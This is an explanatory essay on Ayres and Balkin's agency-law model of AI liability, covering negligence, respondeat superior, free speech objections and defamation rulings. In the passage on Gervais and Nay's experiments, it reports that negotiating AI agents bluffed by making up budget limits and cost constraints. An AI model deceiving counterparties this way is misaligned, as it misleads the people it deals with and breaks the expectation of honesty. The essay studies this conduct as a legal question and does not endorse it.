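# Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin on the Law of Agency as a Model for AI Liability

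## What problem do Ayres and Balkin address, and what law do they borrow?

When software injures someone, an American court has to decide who, if anyone, must pay. In 2024 Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, two professors at Yale Law School, proposed an answer drawn from the law of agency, the body of rules about people who act for other people. An employer often pays for harm that an employee does on the job, and Ayres and Balkin think the people and companies behind an AI program should answer for its harms in a similar way. (An "AI agent", in the computing sense, is software that carries out tasks with little human direction. The name does not make it an agent in law.)

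In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) start from the difficulty that some legal rules impose liability only on a person with a particular state of mind, such as purpose, knowledge or recklessness. Lawyers call this state *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind". Ayres and Balkin point to criminal law, copyright and the law of free speech. A prosecutor who charges someone with making threats online must show that the defendant had some awareness that the statements were threatening. A copyright owner can win without proving intent, but the highest statutory damages, up to $150,000 per work, are for "willful" infringement. Ayres and Balkin write that present AI programs do not have intentions in the way that humans do. A person harmed by the software might therefore recover nothing where liability depends on intention.

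Suppose a newspaper falsely reports that a town's mayor took bribes. Because the mayor is a public official, he can win a defamation suit only by proving "actual malice". This means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was; spite is not required. If a staff reporter made up the bribes, the reporter knew the statement was false, and the publisher may have to pay even if nobody else at the paper knew.

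The U.S. Supreme Court reached such a result in *Cantrell v. Forest City Publishing Co.* (1974). A reporter for Cleveland's *Plain Dealer* had written a feature about the family of a man killed in a bridge collapse, describing the widow's face and manner although she was out throughout his visit. The appeals court found no evidence that the publisher knew of the inaccuracies. The Supreme Court still upheld the verdict against the publisher because the jury could find that the reporter wrote the story as part of his job. The family had sued for invasion of privacy, not defamation, but the trial judge had told the jury to apply the same standard of knowing or reckless falsehood.

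Now suppose the newspaper has a chatbot write its local news and posts the results unread, and the chatbot generates the same false sentence about the mayor. The harm to his reputation is the same, but nobody at the paper knew the sentence was false, because nobody had read it, and Ayres and Balkin say it makes no sense to ask whether a language model acted with actual malice. The mayor can no longer hold the publisher liable through a reporter who knew the sentence was false. He could look for an editor who knew that the program made things up and used it anyway, but he would have to prove that editor's own recklessness.

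Ayres, a lawyer and economist, holds the Oscar M. Ruebhausen chair at Yale. Balkin is the Knight Professor of Constitutional Law and the First Amendment there. He had argued earlier that digital companies owe fiduciary duties to the people whose data they collect, meaning duties of loyalty and care like those a lawyer owes a client. Ayres and Balkin dated their draft 1 June 2024 and posted a summary in July on the Oxford Business Law Blog, in a series on how AI will change the law. The *University of Chicago Law Review Online* published the finished eleven-page essay on 27 November.

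Ayres and Balkin argue that the law of AI is "the law of risky agents without intentions". Some people use AI programs and other people are affected by them, so courts must decide who should be responsible, and under what conditions. One can think of a program as an agent that acts on a person's behalf and creates risks but has no intentions. Courts should then judge its behavior by an objective standard, one that does not depend on what the actor thought, or presume that it intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. In practice, either approach puts the burden on the people and companies that act through the program, design or train it, or host it for others. The aim is to make AI companies bear the costs of the risks they impose on everyone else.

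Much of this goes back to a lecture that Balkin gave at Ohio State University in October 2016 and published the following year, which the 2024 essay links to on its first page. Balkin (2016) took the title, *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data*, from Isaac Asimov, whose fictional robots have three laws built into their programming. Balkin argued that we need laws for the people and organizations that use robots, rather than for the robots. He called the belief that a little person with good or bad intentions sits inside the program the "homunculus fallacy", and the phrase "without intentions" in the later title expresses the same point. He also described a "substitution effect", the changes in social relations when programs replace people, which is close to the later idea of the program as somebody's agent.

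Balkin's own three laws concern the operators of algorithms. Operators owe good faith and fair dealing to their users, clients and customers. Businesses outside such a relationship still have duties to the general public. And nobody may use computing power to push the costs of an activity onto others, which Balkin called "algorithmic nuisance". He thought the best analogy for the harms of algorithmic decisions was pollution, which injures people whatever the polluter intends, rather than intentional discrimination.

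### Negligence, strict liability and design defects

The standards that Ayres and Balkin want to apply come largely from tort law, under which a person who suffers a wrongful injury can claim money from whoever is responsible for it. Most American tort law is state law that judges developed case by case, so it differs from state to state. Lawyers often turn to the Restatements for a general statement of the law. These are summaries of the case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. A Restatement has no legal force until a court adopts it.

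Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives the example of a motorist who looks at a phone instead of the road and causes a fatal collision. The plaintiff must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury of a kind the courts recognize. The test is objective, so a motorist who sincerely believed he could read messages and steer at the same time is still negligent.

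Strict liability does not depend on whether the defendant was careful. If a bottler sells a bottle with an invisible crack and it bursts in a customer's hand, the customer can recover damages without showing that anyone at the plant was careless. According to the Congressional Research Service, one reason courts give is that a business can often bear or insure against the loss more easily than an individual consumer can.

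The cracked bottle has a manufacturing defect because it departs from what the bottler meant to make. A product can also be defective because it lacks adequate warnings, or because its design is bad, in which case every unit has the same fault. Many courts apply a risk-utility test to designs, under which a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk at an acceptable cost. A table saw sold without a blade guard fails this test if a cheap guard would have prevented most injuries and left the saw just as useful. Product liability is classed as strict liability, but Gabison and Xian (2025) observe in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that the inquiry into design can look much like a negligence inquiry, since courts weigh what the manufacturer did against the designs it could have used.

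### Principals, agents and employees

Agency in law is a relationship between two persons, a principal and an agent, either of which may be a company. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, take its elements from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*. The principal shows assent to the agent acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents to do so. A neighbor who sells your car without asking is not your agent, because you never assented. A shop that sells you a coat is not your agent either, because it acts for itself. An agent also owes the principal loyalty and care. Kolt (2026) notes that the Restatement classes computer programs as "instrumentalities" of their users, not as agents. Ayres and Balkin use the agency relationship as an analogy.

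Agency law lets a person do business through others. As Dalley writes in *A Theory of Agency Law*, it also ensures that principals do not escape liability or the other consequences of their choices by using agents. The rules for this depend on whether the agent has made a contract or injured somebody.

An agent's contract binds the principal if the agent had authority to make it. That authority can extend beyond what the principal expressly said. Desai and Riedl imagine a boss who tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant chooses a $150 courier over others charging $100 and $75. The assistant had authority to do so if he or she could reasonably believe the boss consented to that choice, and Desai and Riedl think this is probably the case given the hurry. A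 principal may also be bound by "apparent" authority if its own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act for it. Without such rules, a principal could keep the profitable contracts and disown the bad ones, and people would be unwilling to deal with agents.

A different rule applies to injuries. An employer must pay for torts its employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if it hired, trained and supervised them carefully. This rule is called *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer", and is the most common form of vicarious liability, or liability for another's wrong. The employer's liability is strict, meaning that it does not depend on the employer's own conduct. But H2O's *Vicarious Liability*, a chapter in an open legal casebook, explains that someone who relies on the rule in an ordinary accident case must first prove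 every element of negligence against the employee. If a delivery driver hits a pedestrian while reading a text message, the driver's employer pays. If the driver was careful and the pedestrian ran out from behind a parked bus, neither the driver nor the employer owes anything, because the driver committed no tort.

The rule is hard on careful employers, but it still requires a careless employee. Some courts and scholars justify *respondeat superior* by saying that a business should absorb the injuries it causes as a cost of doing business. But most courts have rejected that rationale, according to Geistfeld (2024), in *Reformulating Vicarious Liability in Terms of Basic Tort Doctrine*. He points out that if it were sufficient, businesses would be strictly liable for every injury they cause, even when nobody was negligent, and the tort system as a whole has never imposed such broad liability.

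The scope of employment further limits an employer's liability. Courts consider the kind of work the employee does and, in most states, the employee's motive. An act is outside the scope when it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. In a 2023 case that Geistfeld discusses, a patient with chronic pain alleged that a physician's assistant had touched her sexually and threatened to withhold her medication. The Utah Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of her claim against his employer because such acts were not of the general kind he was employed to perform. California's courts are more willing to hold employers liable and ask whether the misconduct was a foreseeable risk of the enterprise, but few states have followed them.

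*Respondeat superior* covers employees, but many people who work for others are independent contractors. H2O contrasts a store clerk, whose hours, pay and methods the owner decides, with an electrician who sets a fee and uses his own tools to fix the store's lights. The Ninth Circuit's *Independent Contractor* instruction, a model text for federal juries in the western states, distinguishes employees from contractors by who controls "the manner and means" of the work. Someone who hires a contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's torts. A New York court quoted by the New York Appellate Digest (2015) gave the usual reason, that the hirer cannot control how the contractor performs the work. In an example from the textbook publisher Lumen Learning, a homeowner is not liable when a plumber rushing over to fix a leak causes a traffic accident. Exceptions include inherently dangerous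 work and duties that the law does not allow the hirer to delegate.

Vicarious liability for accidents therefore depends more on employment than on agency. A lawyer in independent practice is the client's agent and can bind the client to a settlement, but the client is not liable if the lawyer runs someone over on the way to court.

A principal can also be liable for its own carelessness in selecting, training, retaining or supervising an agent. Another H2O casebook gives the example of a pizzeria that hires a driver knowing that he likes to drive blindfolded. The injured person must prove that the principal was at fault, which *respondeat superior* does not require, but the claim can succeed where *respondeat superior* fails. If the clinic in a case like Utah's had hired the assistant despite complaints from earlier patients, it could be liable for hiring him even though the assault was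 not part of his job. Similarly, a homeowner who knowingly hired an incompetent plumber could be liable if the plumber flooded the house next door.

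## On what grounds would the people behind an AI be liable?

Ayres and Balkin give three grounds for liability. Someone may have to pay because an AI program acted on their behalf, because they trained, supervised or designed it carelessly, or because they hosted it for others to use and it foreseeably caused harm. More than one ground can apply to the same accident.

### The three grounds

Contracts are the simplest case of liability for what a program does on someone's behalf. Ayres and Balkin cite a Connecticut statute under which "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew about it or reviewed the terms. Suppose a hotel's booking program sells forty rooms overnight to a travel agency's purchasing program, at a price the hotel manager would have refused. The manager cannot get out of the contract by saying he did not know about the sale.

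Ayres and Balkin treat *respondeat superior* as a special case of the same idea. If a courier company replaces its drivers with software and a van runs a red light and causes a collision, the company would be liable much as it would have been for a human driver. *Respondeat superior* ordinarily requires a tort by the employee, and software has no legal duties to breach. Ayres and Balkin address this by judging the program's behavior against an objective standard. Running the red light falls short of how a reasonable driver would behave, regardless of what happened inside the software.

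Ayres and Balkin leave it unclear whether the company must pay if it was careful, for example by buying well-tested software and installing every update. An employer's own care is no defense under *respondeat superior*, and they write that people who use AI should be responsible when the risks of the technology are realized. But they also write that holding programs to objective standards means holding the people who implement them to "standards of reasonable care", and a company that had met those standards would owe nothing.

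A company or developer is at fault for its own careless training, supervision or design. A clinic that let a general-purpose chatbot advise patients on drug doses, without checking how often it made mistakes, could be liable for using it negligently. Ayres and Balkin think the best analogy for the liability of people who build a program is defective product design, judged by the risk-utility test. In the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Volokh (2025) discuss a pedestrian hit by a driverless Waymo car. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar at the Hoover Institution, explains that the pedestrian could sue Google, which runs Waymo, arguing that a better design would have recognized a person in the road. Each side would then bring experts to argue about whether that design would have worked. The pedestrian would avoid this dispute if a court treated the car like an employee and asked only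 how it had driven.

A host must make a program reasonably safe for ordinary use if a reasonable person would know that it may cause harm. Ayres and Balkin would have the host owe this duty to both users and third parties. Agency law has no obvious counterpart, because the host's customers, rather than the host, tell the program what to do. The host is more like a gym that has to keep its machines safe for members.

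A federal court in Florida considered such a claim in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* after the essay came out. A fourteen-year-old boy had become attached to a chatbot on the company's platform and killed himself. His mother alleged that the company had released the chatbot without adequate safeguards for minors. According to *The Listener's First Amendment*, a student law journal article, the court allowed her claims about the design and the lack of warnings to proceed, treating the service as a product for that purpose. The case settled in January 2026, before any appeals court reviewed it. Character Technologies both designed and hosted its service, so the mother's claims also fit the ground of careless design.

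### Substitutes for intention

Ayres and Balkin offer two substitutes for a state of mind. One is an objective standard, and the other is an intention that the law ascribes to an actor regardless of what was in its mind.

Courts already ascribe intentions to people. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, someone who acts knowing that an injury is substantially certain to result is treated as having wanted it. A man who throws a firecracker into a packed elevator as a joke cannot defend himself by saying he meant no harm. The presumption Ayres and Balkin propose for AI programs goes well beyond this rule, because many foreseeable consequences are far from certain. A driver who sets out in fog can foresee a crash, but no court would conclude from that alone that he intended one.

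For the people behind the program, Ayres and Balkin propose a rule that converts the standard for human conduct into a standard for the use of AI:

| What the law requires for a human actor | What it would require for the use of AI |
|---|---|
| Proof of purpose, knowledge or recklessness | Reasonableness on the part of those who design, maintain and implement the program |
| Reasonable care (negligence) | The same |
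| Strict liability | The same |
| A fiduciary's highest care | The same |

The lower three rows follow from a principle that Ayres and Balkin state separately, which is that in general nobody should be able to reduce their duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one. An investment adviser, for example, owes clients a fiduciary's care. If a firm replaces its advisers with a program, it still owes clients that care and must train and maintain the program accordingly.

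Besides preventing a reduction in a firm's duty, the top row can make that duty stricter when software replaces a person. Suppose a rule against securities fraud punishes only those who deceive investors knowingly or recklessly. A broker who carelessly gives a client the wrong figure has not broken the rule. But if the brokerage's chatbot gives out the same figure, the brokerage would be liable under the conversion rule unless it had taken reasonable care with the chatbot.

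Ayres and Balkin point to a similar provision in the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, a bill that Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner introduced in December 2023. The provision would have removed the state-of-mind requirement for certain violations of securities law and imposed strict liability unless the defendant had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation. Congress did not pass the bill.

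### Free speech and the chilling effect

Ayres and Balkin argue that a company should face a stricter rule for its software than for its staff because the best reasons for going easier on people are to protect human liberty and to avoid "chilling" innocent or valuable conduct, which means making people give it up for fear of liability. Their main example is *Counterman v. Colorado*, a 2023 Supreme Court case.

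Billy Counterman was serving four and a half years for stalking, based on messages he had sent on Facebook. Amy Howe reports in *Justices throw out Colorado man's stalking conviction in First Amendment dispute* that the Supreme Court overturned his conviction by seven votes to two. Colorado's courts had asked only whether a reasonable person would see the messages as threats, but the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove at least recklessness. *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*, from the UNC School of Government, explains that a speaker is reckless if he knew others could regard his statements as threatening violence and sent them anyway.

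Justice Elena Kagan explained in her opinion that an objective test could silence lawful speech, because speakers may be unsure which side of the line a statement falls on, worry that a court will get it wrong, or fear the expense of a legal case. Requiring proof of a guilty mind lets some real threats go unpunished but allows other people to speak more freely. Ayres and Balkin argue that these concerns don't apply to a program, which has no personal autonomy or political liberty and does not keep quiet for fear of being sued, so they see no benefit to free speech that would outweigh the harm to society.

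Courts already apply objective tests to some kinds of speech. According to a Federalist Society summary, Justice Amy Coney Barrett argued in dissent that the government may use such tests to restrict nearly every category of unprotected speech other than threats. The majority still thought that threats needed a subjective test.

The trouble with the argument from chilling is that programs do not pay damages. Ayres and Balkin themselves say that human beings are "always the real parties in interest", and a company that expects to be sued may change what its program can say. Volokh described how this could happen in *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, a post on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy. Companies might worry that juries would find even the best possible design unreasonable, and litigation is expensive whether they win or lose. They would therefore limit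 what their programs say, especially about real people, and users would lose accurate information as well as false. Kagan had much the same worries about human speakers. Small companies would worry most, since they can less easily afford lawyers and insurance.

Volokh does not conclude that AI companies should be immune. He points out that makers of other products face the same pressures, and that the legal system has generally let injured people sue them anyway. He also suggests that the subjective test could be applied to the organization behind the program. A court would then ask, for example, what OpenAI knew after someone had sent it proof that its chatbot was spreading a falsehood. This would leave fewer victims without a remedy than looking for intentions inside the software. But a company that had received no such warning would usually escape liability, whereas under the conversion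 rule it could be liable if a reasonable developer would have built the program differently.

Tyler Tone works for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, which campaigns for free speech. In *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (2026), he says the chilling effect is "arguably stronger" for an AI developer than for a newspaper. His reason is that a developer can't check every sentence in advance, as a newspaper can, so it might close off whole subjects. Tone relies on a Ninth Circuit case about two mushroom hunters who needed liver transplants after trusting an encyclopedia. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, and that the publisher had no duty to investigate their accuracy.

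Tone's objection mostly concerns an AI's words. He accepts that ordinary tort law can deal with software that breaks into a computer system, and the same is presumably true of a van that runs a red light. Claims like the one in *Garcia* are harder to classify. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, argues that although the mother alleged a design defect, her claim was about the content of speech, because the harm came entirely from what the chatbot said. If so, the claim would have to pass strict scrutiny, a constitutional test that few restrictions on speech survive.

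Free speech law also protects the audience. In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, Sunstein (2024) writes that although AI is not human, restrictions on it might raise serious constitutional issues if they affect human listeners and readers. In *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, Volokh (2024) thinks listeners' interests are probably the strongest reason to protect what AI programs generate. He notes that people are entitled to read Aristotle, even though courts have held that the dead have no constitutional rights.

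Ayres and Balkin anticipate this argument. They reply that the standard of protection is generally the same whether it rests on the rights of speakers or of listeners. Someone who knowingly publishes a damaging lie about a public figure is still liable even if an audience wanted to hear it. They conclude that listeners' rights would not justify a subjective test for programs, which have no subjective intentions anyway.

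The example in this reply shows only that listeners' rights do not protect a deliberate lie. But the law does protect human speakers who make an honest mistake about a public figure. If listeners' rights lead to the same standard for programs, a program's mistakes should get the same protection, so Ayres and Balkin need a reason for giving the audience less protection when the speaker is a machine. Because a program has no intentions, the usual test is hard to apply to the program itself, but a court could still apply it to the company, as Volokh proposes.

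Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, cites *Smith v. California*, a 1959 Supreme Court case, in support of the audience's side. Los Angeles had convicted a bookseller under an ordinance against having obscene books in a shop. The Court struck down the ordinance because a bookseller who had to answer for the content of every book would stock fewer of them, and his burden "would become the public's burden". Barthold, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, argues that the same would happen if the government put pressure on AI companies. The case is a strong objection to strict liability for what a chatbot says, but less clearly an objection to the conversion rule, under which a company that took reasonable care would not have to answer for every sentence.

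Salib, a law professor who worries about AI catastrophes, argues that the outputs of generative AI are not best understood as anyone's protected speech, contrary to what all these critics assume. If courts agreed with him, most of the constitutional objection would disappear. The judge in *Garcia* was not ready to call the chatbot's output speech, and the settlement left the question open.

### Does an AI program have intentions?

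The essay's other premise is that programs do not have intentions as humans do. In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), Gervais and Nay call two common responses to AI "misguided". The first is to treat programs as emerging legal persons, and the second is to deny that they can have intentions because they have no minds. They cite Ayres and Balkin when describing the second.

Gervais and Nay think intent in law is a tool for deciding who is responsible and has never simply described what went on in someone's head. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court held him to it because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious. Courts also convict corporations of crimes, although a corporation has no mind. Gervais and Nay think the useful question is when a court should treat a program's behavior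 as intentional for a particular legal purpose.

They ran two experiments to see whether AI agents behave in ways that courts take as signs of intent in people. In one, an agent had to build a web server with a login system while the researchers' setup kept causing failures. Software components were missing, the agent lacked permission to use files, network ports were taken, and configuration files became corrupted partway through. Across fifty trials, with the order and severity of the failures randomized, the agent never changed its goal and hardly ever just repeated a command that had failed. It did best when all four kinds of failure were active, apparently because small fixes were hopeless and it had to start again with another approach, such as a different programming language. In some trials, it gave up after writing complete code that the broken environment could not run.

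In the other experiment, two agents negotiated a software license. The buyer's instructions were to keep the cost down, stay flexible and get access to the source code, and the seller's were to maximize revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a template or a list of tactics. All one hundred negotiations ended in agreement, typically in fewer than half the rounds allowed, and the contracts contained terms that were not in the instructions. The agents also bluffed by making up budget limits and cost constraints.

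Courts infer purpose when a person keeps adapting to obstacles, so the results have some legal relevance. But a human gave the agent in the server experiment its goal, and one would expect a good tool to be persistent too. There were no changes of goal in fifty trials, but the true rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. Gervais and Nay say that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, designed and ran the experiments and made the preliminary evaluation with little human steering. They take this as further evidence of autonomy, but it also means that the AI did much of the checking. They do not claim to have shown that the agents are conscious or have minds.

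The bluffing matters more for liability, because a company that knows about it can foresee that its negotiating program may deceive a customer. Ayres and Balkin would then presume that the program intended the deception, so the customer could recover. The customer could also recover under Gervais and Nay's approach, which would hold the company responsible under the agency rule that a principal is generally liable for misrepresentations within the scope of the agent's authority.

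"Metaphysical denial" is therefore an unfair description of Ayres and Balkin's position. They deny only that present programs have intentions as humans do, and they want courts to ascribe intentions where necessary. Gervais and Nay acknowledge this in a footnote, where they credit Ayres and Balkin with both techniques.

Scholars still disagree somewhat about when to ascribe an intention to an AI system. Ayres and Balkin would presume one whenever a consequence was reasonable and foreseeable. Gervais and Nay would have courts weigh five factors: how independently the system acts, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether its design leads people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and where the company has deployed it. The same system might count as acting intentionally in a tort case but not in a criminal one. Weighing these factors is more sensitive to the facts than applying a general presumption,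 but a company would find it harder to predict the outcome.

The larger difference concerns criminal law, which Ayres and Balkin do not exempt from the conversion rule. If a trading firm's program manipulated the market, the rule, read literally, would let a prosecutor convict the firm by proving that it had been careless. Gervais and Nay would generally require proof that someone at the firm knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and disregarded it. They think experiments like theirs will make such knowledge harder to deny.

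## Who pays: the developer, the deployer or the user?

Ayres and Balkin divide responsibility in the most detail when they discuss defamation. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to list the crimes a Mr. Brown has committed, and it generates a dated list of crimes that never took place. Brown might sue the company that trained the model, the company that offers it to the public, or the user who passed the answer on.

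The designers must choose their training material with care, build in filters for harmful output, test the system thoroughly, and keep updating it as new problems appear. They must also warn users if a model is especially likely to be wrong, or if its mistakes would be especially harmful, but a warning does not excuse careless design. A reasonable designer knows that some people will use a chatbot to smear others, so the designers must also guard against that misuse.

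Several companies often contribute to one AI system. One trains the basic model, another fine-tunes it (trains it further for a particular purpose), and a third sells access to it. Ayres and Balkin compare them to the firms that together make a consumer product, each with a duty that depends on its role. A company that fine-tuned a model on unreliable arrest records would presumably be responsible for that choice, while the original developer would not.

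A user is liable for defamation only if he publishes the chatbot's answer. Ayres and Balkin would apply ordinary defamation law, with two qualifications. If he wrote the prompt to get damaging material about a public figure, whether or not it was true, the law should treat that as actual malice. And because a reasonable person knows that chatbots make things up, users must word their prompts carefully and take reasonable steps to verify the results before spreading them. This duty could ease if some models become reliable enough to trust.

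It is unclear how far the duty to verify helps public figures. If the ordinary law applies to the newspaper that posted its chatbot's story without reading it, the mayor must prove more than carelessness to win. But the newspaper also deployed the chatbot, so under the conversion rule it would have to show reasonable care.

### Two rulings on false statements

The essay cites a lawsuit then pending in Georgia. A journalist, Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarize a court case involving a gun-rights group, and the summary falsely included an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled the group's money. Walters sued OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025), this appears to have been the first lawsuit to allege that a chatbot produced defamatory content. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025.

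Walters lost on every point, as Goldman recounts in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. Riehl had seen OpenAI's disclaimers, knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, and worked out within ninety minutes that it had invented the accusation against Walters. The judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the accusation as fact. Walters also failed to prove negligence or, as a public figure, actual malice, and he admitted that he had suffered no actual damages.

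Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing it would make mistakes. The judge replied that this would amount to strict liability, because a developer would have to pay for any mistake "no matter the care it took". Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, and he did not rebut an expert who called OpenAI's efforts industry-leading. He would have needed similar evidence under Ayres and Balkin's approach, such as evidence that OpenAI had left out a workable safeguard.

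The judge gave more weight to disclaimers than Ayres and Balkin would. A disclaimer may stop the user from believing a false statement, but it doesn't protect the victim if the user copies the statement into an email without the disclaimer. Goldman remarks that lawsuits of this kind have no future if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability. He also points out that OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the industry standard by which the court judged it. But he thinks the case was too weak to show much about how a stronger one would end.

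A German court was much less receptive to such defenses a year later. Two Munich publishing companies had complained about Google's AI Overviews, its AI-generated summaries for some searches. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), a search for a company name with the German word for "scam" produced a summary linking the publishers to subscription traps and unjustified bills. Google's autocomplete had suggested the search. The publishers said the summary had confused them with unrelated firms.

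Google argued that its AI Overviews only displayed other people's information, so it should be liable only if it had ignored notice of an obvious violation. German courts apply that rule to ordinary search results. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that the Munich court refused to extend it to the overviews because they make new assertions that appear in none of the linked pages, and Google controls the system that composes them. The court also considered search engines necessary for using the internet, but not the overviews. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* adds that the court worried about leaving victims without any remedy.

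Google also said that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. According to Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, the court answered that the overview read as a complete statement and did not indicate that it might be unreliable. The judgment is dated 28 May 2026 and was reported in June, when Google said it would appeal. Courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have also been willing to hold companies responsible for what their AI generates, and Vetrugno expects Germany's Federal Court of Justice to take up the question in an appeal from Hamm.

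The Munich court ordered Google to stop making the false claims or face fines of up to €250,000 per violation, but it did not award damages. A German court can issue such an order without finding the defendant careless, so the ruling establishes that the statements were Google's own but leaves open whether a careful company must compensate the victims.

### Must a careful company pay?

The essay supports two answers to that question. One is that a court could judge the program's output as it would judge a human agent's work. If a background-check company employs a researcher who carelessly confuses an applicant with a convicted burglar of the same name, the company must pay under *respondeat superior*. It would still have to pay if it replaced him with software that made the same mistake. Otherwise it would owe less than before, contrary to the principle that using an AI agent should not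 reduce anyone's duty of care.

Alternatively, a court could judge only what the people behind the program did. Ayres and Balkin say that a language model should be compared to a defectively designed product rather than a negligent journalist. The designers would owe nothing if they had built the model with reasonable care, even if a human who wrote the same sentence would have been negligent. Ayres and Balkin end their discussion of defamation by recommending a "negligence-based approach". Ramakrishnan quotes that passage in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* and counts them among the few scholars who favor negligence for AI.

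Ayres and Balkin would also excuse careful companies in copyright cases. AI companies argue that training on copyrighted works is fair use, which needs no permission. Ayres and Balkin would allow this defense only to companies that take reasonable steps to prevent copying. A company might have to block outputs that reproduce large chunks of its training material, disable prompts that contain unlicensed works, and remove content when a copyright owner asks, much as websites already do under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. If it took sufficient steps, its practices would be fair use, and courts would not need to examine each output for infringement. Some outputs would still copy protected works, and the copyright owners would bear that loss.

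One way to reconcile the two answers is to apply them to different companies. A deployer that replaces its staff with software would be liable for the software's output as it was for the staff's work, and a developer would be liable only for careless design. This fits the distinction between acting through an agent and building a product, but Ayres and Balkin do not say that they intend this reading.

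### What the choice means in money

An invented example shows how much depends on who pays. A company, the deployer, sells background reports on job applicants using a model licensed from a developer. Without precautions, every 1,000 reports contain 20 false accusations, each of which costs the victim $5,000. The developer can install a filter for $10,000 that removes 60 percent of these errors. The deployer can check the reports for $15,000 and catch three-quarters of the errors that reach it. A second review would cost another $12,000 and catch one more error.

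| Precautions | Their cost | Errors left | Harm to victims | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | $0 | 20 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Filter only | $10,000 | 8 | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| Check only | $15,000 | 5 | $25,000 | $40,000 |
| Filter and check | $25,000 | 2 | $10,000 | $35,000 |
| Filter, check and second review | $37,000 | 1 | $5,000 | $42,000 |

If courts compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents, negligence requires the filter and the check but not the second review, which would cost $12,000 to prevent $5,000 of harm. Once both firms have taken the required precautions, the two remaining victims bear their own losses of $10,000.

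Under strict liability the deployer pays the $10,000. It still would not buy the second review, because compensating one more victim is cheaper, but it might leave the business. If its profit after paying for precautions is $8,000 on every 1,000 reports, it loses $2,000 after compensating victims and stops selling the reports. Under negligence it keeps the $8,000 and continues to sell them, although its victims lose more than it earns. The public may or may not be better off if it stops, depending on who else benefits. If employers gain $5,000 more from the reports than they pay for them, stopping does more harm than good, because the deployer and employers together gain $13,000 and the victims lose $10,000.

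Judging the output as if it were a human researcher's work does not always lead to the same payment as strict liability. The deployer pays if a careful researcher would have noticed that the burglar had a different date of birth. But if the court record itself named the wrong man and nobody could have known, the researcher would not have been negligent, so the deployer owes nothing.

If the deployer carelessly skips its check, 8 errors remain instead of 2, so its carelessness causes 6 errors, or $30,000 of harm. If the developer carelessly skips its filter instead, 5 errors remain, and its carelessness causes 3 of them, or $15,000 of harm. But no victim knows whether the missing precaution would have caught the error in his own report. An American plaintiff ordinarily has to show only that it probably would have. The probability is 75 percent for the check and 60 percent for the filter, so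 if a court accepted these averages as proof, every victim would win and the careless firm would pay for more harm than it caused. If the court required evidence about the individual report, perhaps no victim would win.

Ramakrishnan expects courts to be flexible about proof of causation. When a company fails to give a warning, for example, courts often presume that the victim would have heeded it. Some courts also let a jury infer causation when a careless act made a certain kind of accident more likely and that kind of accident then happened.

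### Who is the principal?

The example assumes that the deployer is the principal, but several firms may have shaped the program. In *AI Entities as AI Agents*, Lior (2020) considers whether a court should choose among them by asking who sent the program on the task or who was best able to monitor, supervise and guide it. She prefers the second question, about control, because a program is always serving somebody and does not take on separate missions as a human agent does. The answer will often be the developer at first, and more often the owner or operator as AI becomes widespread.

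She gives the example of a security robot that runs over an infant while patrolling a shopping mall's parking lot. If the mall owns the robot, chooses its route and can monitor it remotely, the mall is probably the principal. If the designer knew about the malfunction and failed to update the software, the designer is a principal too. In another example, a technology company follows the recommendations of a hiring algorithm that discriminates. The company is the sole principal if it chose the criteria, but the algorithm's creators may share liability if they built the criteria in.

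When there are several principals, Lior would make them jointly and severally liable, so the victim can collect the full amount from any of them. This helps the applicants in the background-check example if both firms skip their precautions. Either precaution would have stopped 9 of the 20 errors, so each firm could blame the other. Joint liability leaves the firms to settle that dispute between themselves.

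Lior opposes naming the principal in advance by statute, because control varies from case to case. Without such a statute, however, firms may not know which of them needs insurance until after the accident. Her test also raises some of the questions about fault that strict liability is meant to avoid. For example, the robot's designer becomes a principal because it knew of a defect and did nothing, which would ordinarily be called negligence.

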